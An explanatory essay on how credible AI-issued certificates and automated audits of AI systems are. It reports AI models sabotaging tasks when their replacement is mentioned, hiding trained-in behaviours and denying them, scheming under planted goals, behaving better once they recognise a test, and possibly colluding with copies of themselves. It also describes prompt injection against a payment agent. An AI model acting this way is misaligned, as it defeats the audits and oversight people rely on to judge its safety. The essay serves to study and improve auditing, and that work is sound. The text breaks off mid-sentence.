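# Credibility of AI-Based Certification and Audit of AI Systems

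## What a certificate for an AI system claims

In certification, an independent body examines a product, process or organisation and publishes a written assurance that it meets certain requirements. This lets people rely on things they lack the time and skill to examine themselves. Aircraft and medical devices have had certificates for decades, but AI systems are only beginning to get them. A certificate for an AI system is a published statement by a named issuer that a named version of the system meets stated requirements for a stated period.

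Companies already sell AI assurance, which covers measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance business in 2024 (*Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, 2025). In the United States, a White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on large AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, points out that the accord does not define who may do the assessing or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

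AI models now do much of the testing behind these assessments. Some proposals would also have a panel of AI models examine another AI system, vote on it and issue the certificate. Whether that certificate is credible depends first on what it claims, which is often less than a quick reader assumes, and then on how good the panel is.

### Who assesses, who decides, who checks the certifier

People in the field use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. An evaluation can produce a number without a verdict. An audit is narrower. A qualified party works systematically through an organisation's records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets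 a standard, so the auditor needs the requirements before starting. An audit still produces only information, and *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) stresses that it does not hold anyone to account by itself, because somebody else has to understand the findings and act on them.

Certification adds a decision and a public statement. The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard for all industries. It divides the work into steps: gathering evidence about the object by testing, inspecting or auditing it; reviewing whether that evidence is adequate; deciding whether it demonstrates that the object meets the requirements; and publishing a statement based on that decision. The statement counts as certification only if it comes from a third party, meaning a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no interest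 in the object as a user. If a developer publishes the same statement about its own model, it is called a "declaration".

An accreditor attests that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work, but gives no opinion on any AI system. Accreditation is optional. ISO advises buyers to look for it, but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

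ISO 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, illustrates all the layers. ISO wrote the standard but does not certify organisations. A certifier's audit team examines the company and recommends for or against certification, and a formal decision follows, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes. The certifier must follow its own set of requirements, which iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* summarises, and is overseen by an accreditor. The American accreditor ANAB granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024 and accredited the audit firm Sensiba the following May. The certificate carries the certifier's name, and ISO states explicitly that the certifier is responsible for it.

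A reader who trusts an accredited certificate is trusting a chain of organisations, and only the assessors at the bottom have looked at the company. For ISO 42001, those assessors look mainly at management, including policies, controls and who answers to whom. A newer scheme, AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending messages or making payments. The security executive Lenny Zeltser says that AIUC-1 attests to the agent and ISO 42001 to the management system around it, and that a buyer with only one of them has an incomplete picture. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, is piloting an assurance certification with the company behind AIUC-1 and expects a full launch in early 2027, the Journal of Accountancy reports.

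### What has to be on the certificate

The claim "This agent is safe" is useless because it leaves out the tasks, the users and the attackers, and no assessor could say which observation would refute it. For a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads and pays invoices, one real danger is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document so that the agent obeys them instead of its user. A testable certificate for this agent would need at least the following.

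| Element | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Subject and version | Agent version 4.2: a specific model, set of standing instructions and list of tools |
| Requirement | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 injection attempts lead to a payment that the user did not authorise |
| Conditions of use | Invoices up to €5,000 from registered suppliers; a person approves anything larger |
| Evidence examined | 3,000 attempts, drawn at random from a named collection of attacks, and the payment logs; no unauthorised payment |
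| Period | Six months, ending early if the model, instructions or tools change |
| Issuer | The certifier, and its accreditor if it has one |

The requirement determines the number of attempts needed. If the agent fails on a share *p* of attempts, the chance that it survives *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, that is just under 5%, so 3,000 attempts without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse at the usual 95% confidence. Three hundred such attempts would rule out only rates of about 1 in 100 or worse. The inference holds only for attacks like those in the collection, not for new kinds that a thief might invent.

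Real certificates, or at least their announcements, can be vague about each item in the table. In August 2026, KPMG announced an AIUC-1 certificate for the agent platform aIQ Capture (KPMG, 2026). The announcement mentions the product, the standard and more than 900 technical tests, including tests for prompt injection and hallucination (confident false output). It does not give the version, the pass mark or the number of failed tests. The report behind the certificate may well include those details, but most people will see only the announcement. According to Sensiba, AIUC-1 changes every quarter, so the standard's name alone does not fully specify which requirements the product met.

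The conditions of use are the easiest part of a certificate to overlook. An AIUC-1 assessment starts with a choice of which agents to cover, and Schellman reports that companies with several typically begin with the riskiest. This is sensible, but it means a company with ten agents may hold a certificate for only one of them. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. For this reason, *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act through their users' accounts, proposes tying certificates to specific tasks. Permission to compare product listings would not carry over to making payments, and an agent that completes its task would pass only if it also stayed within its authorised limits and left a record that others can review.

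The evidence row should also show how far the assessors had to rely on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which range from relying heavily on information from the company to being able to rule out material deception by it. They write that current practice reaches the first level at best and that the top two are not yet feasible. The levels are meant for audits of whole companies, but the same limit applies to certificates for single systems. For now, nearly every certificate depends on the assumption that the developer did not seriously deceive the assessors.

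ISO 42001 certificates are valid for three years, with annual checks. AIUC-1 certificates are valid for 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, a company that holds one. Brundage and colleagues want a stricter limit than a fixed expiry date. They propose that findings state explicit validity conditions and lapse automatically when an important assumption stops holding.

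Several researchers want certificates that software can read, so that one agent could check another's before dealing with it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists an identifier, a capability tier, benchmark scores, the auditor's identity, a timestamp and expiry conditions as the contents of such a certificate, but notes that there is still no formal protocol for issuing, renewing and revoking one. *AgentDID* (2026) prints a sample credential with an overall score of 0.785 on a named version of a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The score is the simple average of four others, which range from 0.68 for operating a computer to 0.89 for lateral thinking. Although software can read it, the sample has no pass mark, so the reader has to decide whether 0.68 is good enough for an agent with access to a company's machines.

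### Claims that a machine can settle and claims that need judges

Some claims can be accepted without trusting anyone's opinion, most clearly those backed by a proof. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that selected actions of an agent carry a compact certificate proving that the action satisfies a formal specification, which is a rule written in logic. The purchasing agent might attach one to each payment to show that the amount is under the limit and the supplier is on the register. The bank's software could check the certificate instead of trusting the agent, in some versions without seeing the private data behind it. The check cannot establish that the rule was the right one or that the goods on the invoice arrived.

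A test with known answers comes next. Scoring it is mechanical because the assessor already has the answer key. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who may not know how reliable a programming agent is in general, but can run software to verify the piece of code it delivered.

Other claims are more general, such as "this model has no hidden goals" or "the safeguards are adequate". ISO/IEC's definition of inspection covers both kinds, since an inspector determines whether an object conforms to detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, to general ones. Nearly everything people most want to know about an advanced AI system currently falls under general requirements.

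Some of these claims can be split into smaller ones. "Adequate safeguards" for the purchasing agent might mean that a monitor examines every payment, which assessors can verify from the logs. It might also mean that the monitor catches 95 of 100 bad payments that the assessors plant, which they can verify with a test. Whether 95 is enough is a judgment that testing can't settle. Whoever writes the standard can make that judgment once, in public, before knowing which companies will pass. That seems much better than making it at the end of an assessment, when a paying client is waiting.

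The claim "no hidden goals" is harder to break into parts that can be checked. Assessors can look for known signs, but concluding from their absence that a system has no hidden goals is a judgment. It is less reliable than the same inference about a bridge or a drug, because a capable model may behave differently under test. Brundage and colleagues expect deliberately deceptive outputs and strategic underperformance to become more likely as systems improve. An honest certificate would state who the assessors were, what access they had, which methods they used and for how long, and that they found nothing. Chan and colleagues write that a certificate should contain only claims about what can feasibly be known given the state of the science, and they doubt that anyone can yet give useful bounds on whether an agent will *ever* break a safety constraint. Diakopoulos cites earlier research cautioning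 that some of AI's effects on society do not lend themselves to audits at all, partly because they take a long time to appear.

The choice of assessor matters mainly for claims that rest on judgment, and these claims cause most of the difficulty with AI-issued certificates. If a claim rests on a proof, or on a test whose items are open, a doubter can run the check again, so it makes little difference whether a person or an AI model ran it first. The only way to recheck a judgment is to judge again, so a certificate based on one is only as credible as the judges.

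### Four degrees of AI involvement

"AI-based certification" can mean at least four arrangements, which differ in how much of the judging and deciding people hand over to AI. A panel here is a group of assessors whose judgments are combined into one result by a fixed rule.

1. *AI as a tool for a human assessor.* Models write test cases, run them and sort the evidence, and a person forms the judgment. This is existing practice. Fieldguide (2026) sells AI agents that work alongside the staff of audit and advisory firms, and those agents themselves hold an AIUC-1 certificate, for which Schellman did the assessing.
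2. *AI as a member of a mixed panel.* Models and people both give judgments, and the rule counts both. The nearest thing on sale is in a neighbouring trade. Gaetano (2026), in *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs*, reports on a firm that offers external quality assessments by a team made up mainly of AI agents. For certificates of AI systems, a mixed panel with a formal vote is still a proposal.
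3. *An all-AI panel that advises a human certifier.* This keeps the shape of an ISO 42001 certification, where one group recommends and a separate decision follows, but the group that recommends has no people in it. It too is a proposal.
4. *An all-AI panel whose vote issues the certificate.* Nobody reviews the individual case. People write the rules and choose the models, and the count of votes does the rest. This is the most ambitious of the proposals.

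The boundaries between the degrees are less sharp than the list suggests. Brundage and colleagues want AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to show to auditors directly. The auditor still signs, so this belongs to the first degree, but the auditor's judgment of that material is only as reliable as the model's summary or analysis. Similarly, the third degree becomes the fourth if the human certifier approves whatever they are given.

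The standard vocabulary constrains the fourth, because ISO/IEC defines third-party work as the work of an independent "person or organization", and an AI panel is neither. Models could cast every vote, but an organisation would still have to put its name on the certificate and would therefore be the certifier.

Early in 2025, Chan and colleagues described how certificates for agents might work and left several questions open. They asked who should make each claim and how others could verify it, how someone dealing with an agent can tell that the certificate belongs to that particular running copy, and when an issuer should revoke a certificate. They also asked how certificates would fit with existing auditing, which existing tools for digital credentials could carry them, what oversight certifiers should face, and what recourse people should have when a certificate is wrong. Human certification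 answers most of these questions, though not always well, through named firms, accreditors, complaint procedures and courts. An all-AI panel could use some of these through the organisation behind it. But to establish that the panel itself is competent and impartial, an accreditor can't rely on interviews and diplomas and needs a way to measure those qualities in AI models.

### How much a certificate should change a reader's mind

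The credibility of a certificate is how much it should change a reader's belief that the AI system under assessment meets the requirements.

Suppose 1,000 AI systems apply for a certificate and 100 of them are unfit, meaning they do not meet the requirements. Before any assessment, a buyer who picks one at random has a 10% chance of getting an unfit system. Two certifiers each pass 97% of the fit systems, which is 873 of 900, but the strict one also passes 20% of the unfit systems and the lax one passes 80%.

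| | Strict certifier | Lax certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fit systems certified | 873 | 873 |
| Unfit systems certified | 20 | 80 |
| Unfit share among certified | 2.2% | 8.4% |
| Unfit share among refused | 75% | 43% |

A certificate from the strict certifier cuts the buyer's risk by more than three quarters, while one from the lax certifier cuts it only from 10% to 8.4%. Yet the lax certifier can truthfully advertise that more than nine in ten of its certificates are deserved, that it passes nearly every good system, and that it refuses some applicants. These claims don't distinguish it from a certifier worth paying for. Its certificates are usually deserved mainly because most applicants were fit to begin with.

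The odds that a certified system is fit equal the odds before certification multiplied by the ratio of the pass rate for fit systems to the pass rate for unfit ones. The strict certifier's ratio is 97/20, or 4.85, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 44 to 1. The lax certifier's ratio is 97/80, or about 1.2, which turns the same odds into about 11 to 1. A certifier that passed 97% of fit and unfit systems alike would have a ratio of 1, so its certificate would not change the odds.

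The share of applicants that are unfit also matters. If half were unfit, 17% of the strict certifier's certificates would go to unfit systems, a higher risk than an uncertified system carried in the first example. Applicants may also differ from the market as a whole, since a firm with something to hide may want the seal more. Suppose 10% of all systems are unfit, but 30% of those submitted for certification are. Then 26% of the lax certifier's certificates go to unfit systems, and a buyer who insists on a certificate is more likely to get an unfit system than one who picks at random from the whole market.

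Chan and colleagues report that TRUSTe, later TrustArc, certified the privacy practices of websites, often without carrying out any checks. They cite 2009 work by Benjamin Edelman with evidence that sites with a TRUSTe certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

These calculations address only whether the system meets the stated requirement. A buyer could have excellent reason to believe that the purchasing agent resists 999 in 1,000 injection attempts and still know nothing about whether it pays the same invoice twice.

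The result in the example depends most on the share of unfit systems that get certified, which is also the hardest figure to learn. A certified unfit system looks like a fit one until something goes wrong, which may take years if failures are rare. The rate can't be found in the certifier's own files, because the certifier records false passes (certificates granted to unfit systems) as ordinary passes. To measure the rate sooner, somebody has to give the assessors systems with known faults and count how many they pass.

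## Testing an AI auditor on models with known faults

Since 2025, researchers have tested AI auditors on models with seeded faults, which they train into the models on purpose. So far, the auditors have found these faults less often than most people would want from a certifier, and their success rate depends heavily on how the researchers introduced the fault.

### How an automated audit runs

Petri is a typical automated auditor, an open-source tool that the AI developer Anthropic released in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Britain's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

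An audit starts with a *seed instruction*, a short description in ordinary language of what to look for. For the purchasing agent that pays invoices, a seed might be: "The agent discovers that it paid a supplier twice last week. See whether it tells its user." An auditor model turns this into a scenario by writing the subject's standing instructions and inventing a ledger and a payment tool. It then writes the user's messages and makes up whatever the tools return, choosing what to try next after each reply. It can also roll the conversation back and take another route, or write the opening words of a reply and have the subject continue it.

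A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and concerning behaviour in general. Petri summarises the results and picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to read. For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the January 2026 version, which had 181 seeds. Each subject went through all of them twice, with a different auditor model each time, and three judge models scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per subject.

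Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with each other, because their absolute size depends on the share of seeds that could bring out the behaviour at all, which is largely arbitrary. This makes a fixed pass mark hard to justify. A standard could fix the seeds, the auditor and the judge, but repeat runs would still differ because Petri by default generates a new environment each time. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* (2026) calls repetitions of "the same" scenario hard to compare for this reason.

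Petri's ownership also raised a concern, because Anthropic developed the tool and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out as the lowest-risk model in the first round of results, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that others would see the results as neutral. The transfer helps with impartiality, but the audits can still miss faults.

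When Petri produces a transcript that seems to show bad behaviour, anyone can read it and judge whether the behaviour is really bad. A clean result is much harder to interpret, because the model may have no fault of the kind the seed instructions were meant to reveal, or it may have one that the auditor failed to bring out. Nobody can tell which is true of a model whose faults are not already known, yet a certificate depends on the clean result.

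### The first hit rates

In 2025 Anthropic built three auditing agents and tested each on models with deliberately planted faults. The first, an investigator, had to find a goal that researchers had trained a model to pursue and keep secret. Anthropic had earlier given the same task to four teams of human researchers, and three of them found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal state. Under realistic conditions it found the goal in 13% of attempts, and it tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and used an outer loop to pool their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

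The second agent had the easier task of building a test for a behaviour that researchers named. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once, without looking for a particular fault. It elicited 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

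The games differed too much for a strict comparison, but the gap between 88% and 13% fits the distinction between specific and general claims. An auditor can write a test for a fault it already knows to look for, but to support a claim like "no hidden goals", it first has to think of what the fault might be.

Anthropic lists several reasons for caution. It developed the investigator on the same game it used for the test, so the result may overstate the agent's ability. The agents also sometimes failed in ways a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. The exercise used very few planted faults, and an auditor that does well on one hidden goal may not do well on others.

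### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to address the shortage. It contains 56 models, all made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in certain circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else, and another favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy.

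Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers planted it in two ways and then used two methods to train the model not to admit it. The first way of planting it was to train the model on 3,000 sample conversations that show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown it. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues report confessions on about 51% of prompts for the models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on conversations. To reduce this, the researchers used an automated questioner to draw out confessions, had another model rewrite the replies to remove them, and trained on the rewritten replies. The more severe variant, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and cut the rates to about 2% and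 1%.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each subject 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

| What the auditor could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the subject to continue, in batches | 58.0% |
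| Chat, plus user messages that the subject writes itself, in batches | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forced opening words for replies, in batches | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus the same three techniques without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus a set of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus "steering" the subject's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

"In batches" means that a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all on the subject and gave the auditor the results. The techniques were the same as in the fifth row, where they did not improve the results. When the agent had to decide for itself whether to use them, it rarely did. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, it never tried it.

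Some tools misled the auditors. Steering the audited models towards honesty made them admit to misdeeds they were not inclined to commit, and the auditors followed these false leads. The Petri transcripts came mostly from scenarios about high-stakes sabotage, which have little to do with faults such as flattery or invented citations, and auditors that read them focused on sabotage too. Auditors also sometimes misinterpreted accurate evidence. One model grew steadily more excitable as a conversation went on, and the Petri summaries described this, but the auditors attributed it to sycophancy.

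A certifier can learn little about an auditor from a list of its tools. A certificate that lists interpretability methods should carry less weight than one that gives a hit rate for the auditor's model and tools together, on faults like the ones it was hired to find.

The hit rate depends just as much on which models are tested. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, models trained on documents and then given the milder training not to disclose their behaviours. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, trained on conversations and then with KTO, where no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A certifier could therefore more than double its advertised hit rate by testing on the easiest group instead of the hardest.

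The earlier market had 1,000 applicants, 100 of them unfit. Assuming, generously, that an auditor never rejects a fit system, one with the best tool's 58% hit rate would pass 42 unfit systems, and 4.5% of its certificates would be wrong. With a 22.2% hit rate, it would pass about 78 unfit systems, and 8% of its certificates would be wrong. Without certificates, buyers faced a 10% risk of choosing an unfit system.

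AuditBench's results also depend heavily on generous test conditions. Every model has a planted fault and the auditor gets ten guesses, so an agent that reported ten suspected faults in every model would not be penalized for the wrong ones. A certifier has to pass some models, so its test set needs sound models mixed in with the faulty ones, and the auditor must not know how many of each there are.

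Haiku 4.5, the auditor, was no longer among the strongest models when the benchmark came out, and far better ones exist now. They may well score higher, but someone has to run them on the benchmark to find out. Future audited models may also be better at hiding things than a Llama model trained on a few thousand examples of concealment.

### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a better auditor finds every seeded fault in a test. The arithmetic is the same as for the purchasing agent's 3,000 injection attempts. If the *n* faults are independent, then with 95% confidence the auditor's true miss rate *m* satisfies

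*m* < 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The bound is 63% for three faults, 5.2% for 56, and about 1% for 300. When the number of faults, *n*, is large, 3/*n* is a close enough approximation.

Small tests therefore prove very little, even when the results look good. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent caught all three of three saboteur models, but that count alone cannot rule out that the pair would miss more than half of all saboteurs. A single miss also raises the upper bound on the miss rate considerably. For an auditor that catches 55 of 56, the bound is 8.2%.

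The assumption most likely to fail is that the tests are independent. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If an auditor that recognises one flattering model would recognise all four, a perfect score amounts to 14 independent successes, and the bound is 19% instead of 5.2%. The correct bound is probably between the two, since the training method clearly affects difficulty too. To reach 300 independent tests, a certifier would need many different faults, because training more models with the same few would not be enough.

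The faults must also be new to the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of their 56 models and have since published all 56. Publishing them was right for research, but anyone can now develop an auditor against them, and a future auditor model's training data may include descriptions of them. An accreditor that wanted to test certifiers would have to keep making new faulty models and keep them secret until the test was over.

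### Planted faults and natural ones

The bound also assumes that the seeded faults are representative of the faults in real subjects. Nobody knows whether they are, and there is evidence of distortion in both directions.

Planted faults can be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow thing changes a small, readable part of it, whereas a fault that developed over the whole course of training may be spread more thinly. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of models trained to accept false facts, auditors could often find the planted fact by asking the model whether it held any surprising beliefs. This worked because of quirks in the training documents, so it would not help find a natural fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in clinical models and had an auditing agent look for them. How often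 a model stated its bias correlated strongly (0.79, where 1 is perfect) with how often the agent found it without looking inside the model. An auditor will therefore score well on a test set full of models that often state their biases.

AuditBench's models were trained not to admit their faults, whereas a model with an accidental fault would not have had this training. Some of the planted faults are also barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models, made from Qwen3-14B, against two criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Seven met both criteria. An auditor that found nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been largely right,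 but would have been marked wrong if scored against the model's documented behaviour.

The same paper reports that its own method for uncovering behaviours worked on all seven of the remaining models. By the formula above, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 35%, and it applies to faults that had already proved easy to trigger. It was still right to check the seeded faults before testing the method, and anyone who tests auditors should do the same. The check takes little effort because the people who planted the fault know how to provoke it.

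### Auditing a subject with no answer key

Google DeepMind's Gram audits models without seeded faults. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) placed Gemini models in 17 simulated workplaces that gave them some incentive to commit sabotage. Gram builds on Petri but concentrates on agents that write code and do research. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the post that presented the work, reports that the rate rose to 8% when the auditor actively tried to provoke them.

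These are rates of observed misbehaviour, and they can't be compared with AuditBench's hit rates because nobody knows what else Gemini was disposed to do that the 17 scenarios didn't bring out. The misbehaviour that did appear was also hard to interpret. Lindner and colleagues attribute much of it to "overeagerness", meaning that Gemini pursued the task too hard or committed too fully to a role.

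To find the causes, they built a second agent that changes one detail of a scenario and reruns it. In one scenario, the model being tested had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing that model, and it committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights lowered the rate to 0.2%. Sabotage tended to fall close to zero when scenarios were more realistic and contained fewer nudges.

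In the discussion under the post, the Gram team argued that if a few words can trigger bad behavior in a model, that is effectively a misalignment problem, because people will never manage to avoid all such words. For a certificate, this view seems right, rather than the alternative that Gemini is fine and the scenarios were leading. Real offices contain spreadsheets with tactless sentences in them. If a model meets a requirement of "sabotage in fewer than 1% of runs" only when such sentences are absent, the certificate should list their absence as a condition of use, so that buyers can see how odd the condition is.

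The team also ran tests in DeepMind's real internal code. In some runs, it used something close to a seeded fault by giving Gemini a hidden goal in its prompt, such as securing legal personhood for language models. Such prompts could lead models to scheme in sophisticated ways, which at least confirms that the tests have something to detect when scheming is present. Planting a fault by prompt takes minutes, but a goal given in a prompt may be easier to spot than one acquired in training.

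### Subjects that recognise the test

A model that can tell an audit from real work may behave better during the audit. Models audited with Petri often can tell, because another AI model invents the office, the colleagues and the files, and makes mistakes in doing so. Anthropic included this caveat with its first Petri results, as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best score, tended to speculate about whether it was being tested.

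Petri 2.0 added two countermeasures to make subjects less likely to recognize a test. A classifier now checks each message before the auditor sends it and returns it for rewriting if it looks implausible. Anthropic's researchers also rewrote the seeds by hand, adding concrete names and background and making the temptation less obvious. On Claude models, the new seeds alone lowered the rate at which subjects remarked that they were in a test by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. About half of the remarks remained, and the measure includes only what a subject writes down. Some subjects also missed the subtler temptations, so the audit no longer tested how they would have responded to them.

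A second measure of realism uses a judge model instead of the subject's own statements. The judge compares an audit transcript with a transcript of real use and picks the one it classifies as real. If the two were indistinguishable, it would pick the audit half the time. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that the judge picked Petri's audits of coding agents 4.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the rate rose to 32.8%.

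More realistic materials help only to a limited extent, because the scenario itself can reveal that it is a test. In a scenario where the subject could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with real materials and reached only 19.3% even with a rewritten seed. Judges were also suspicious of genuine conversations when they involved harmful requests. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found the same problem in audits for sycophancy, where more lifelike user messages did not make the whole transcript harder to recognise as an audit.

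The most thorough attempt so far is *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). Its auditor drafts a move, gets the subject model's feedback on how realistic it looks, revises it, and keeps whichever version the subject rates as more realistic. For coding agents, the researchers also ran the subject in the real software people use it with. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a post on the same work, reports that the drafting method tripled the realism win rate for three of four subjects and halved their remarks about being tested, though the win rate stayed below 50%. The method also relies on the subject to give honest advice on how to fool it, and the post acknowledges that a subject might collude with other copies of itself. The title of *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* suggests that the win rate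 is also not a very reliable measure.

It is unclear how much all this distorts results today. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks when the audits became more realistic. In the later study, concerning behaviour rose slightly in two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. Gram's team saw Gemini misbehave because it took the exercise for a test of its ability to deceive. So one can't assume that a model behaves worse in real use than in an audit by some fixed amount.

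Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports on experiments at the nonprofit lab Transluce in which models answered more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an employee of an AI lab. The average effect was small, but the trend is more worrying than its size. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their written reasoning, and newer ones no longer do. Methods that count such remarks will find fewer of them, whether or not models still recognize who they are talking to.

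Most seeded faults don't test whether an auditor can catch a model that behaves well when it suspects a test. A model that flatters everybody, for example, will also flatter the auditor. The closest case in AuditBench is a model that changes its behaviour for Anthropic researchers, which the auditor rarely caught using plain chat. When a helper had the model write user messages itself, the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with milder training, but only because training had left the model prone to inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, which exposed the trigger. An auditor of advanced models should have to show its hit rate on models that misbehave only when nothing suggests a test, although such models are harder to build.

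### Judges that are weaker than the subject

The auditor in AuditBench was probably a more capable model than the Llama it examined. But certifiers of the newest systems will often have a judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the system it examines.

Such a judge counts a correct answer as a failure whenever its own answer is wrong, and the better the subject, the more often this happens. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this can reverse a ranking on yes-or-no questions. If several models are right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions the judge gets wrong, the judge ranks the best of them last.

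The natural remedy is to pay experts to check a random sample of the answers and to correct the judge's average by the error they find:

estimated pass rate = average of the judge's scores on many answers + average of (true score − judge's score) on the checked answers.

This gives the right result on average however biased the judge is. The aim is to replace many expert labels with a cheap judge and a few expert labels. Dorner and colleagues show that the reduction depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the true ones. Even with unlimited judge scores, the number of expert labels needed falls by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), and no other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the subject succeeds at its task. The factor is then at most two, so the judge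 can replace at most half of the expert labels.

An example helps explain this limit. Suppose a subject gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them bad, and an AI judge makes 50 mistakes in grading them. The judge could do this by approving every answer, which would make it worthless. In the best case, it flags all 50 bad answers and 50 good ones, so half of its alarms are false. The squared correlation is then ρ² = 0.47, and the certifier needs 526 expert labels to get the precision that 1,000 would give without the judge. In both cases, the judge agrees with the experts 95% of the time, so that agreement rate alone is not a strong reason to trust it.

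In experiments with general-knowledge questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two, often well below, except when strong models judged a much weaker one. The models in those tests are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the choice of model.

An AI judge can reduce the need for experts by at most a factor of two if judging is about as hard as the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the subject, the limit rises to four, and it keeps rising as the judge makes fewer mistakes. For the purchasing agent, a modest judge is enough, because checking the supplier register to see whether a payment was authorised is far easier than resisting a clever attack. But deciding whether an advanced model's research plan hides a flaw may be as hard as writing the plan. A certifier that makes claims of this kind should budget for at least half the expert work it would need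 without an AI judge.

The limit applies to any imperfect judge, including, as Dorner and colleagues point out, a majority vote of crowdworkers. A panel of AI models that votes on a verdict likewise counts as a single judge. It avoids the factor-of-two limit only if its majority verdict is more accurate than the subject, which depends on how often its members make the same mistake.

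## How many independent opinions a panel of AI models holds

A certifier that uses a panel of nine AI models hopes they will catch each other's mistakes. If one overlooks a purchasing agent's double payment, the other eight may notice it. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and in most experiments so far, AI judges have tended to get the same cases wrong. A panel of nine can provide about as much information as two independent judges.

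### What the jury theorem promises

The hope that a panel of AI models will be more accurate than a single model rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The theorem concerns a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than one half, and that voters err independently, so learning that one voter is wrong about a case does not change the probability that another is wrong. Under these assumptions, a larger group is right more often than a smaller one, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows.

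For an odd number of voters *k*, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of

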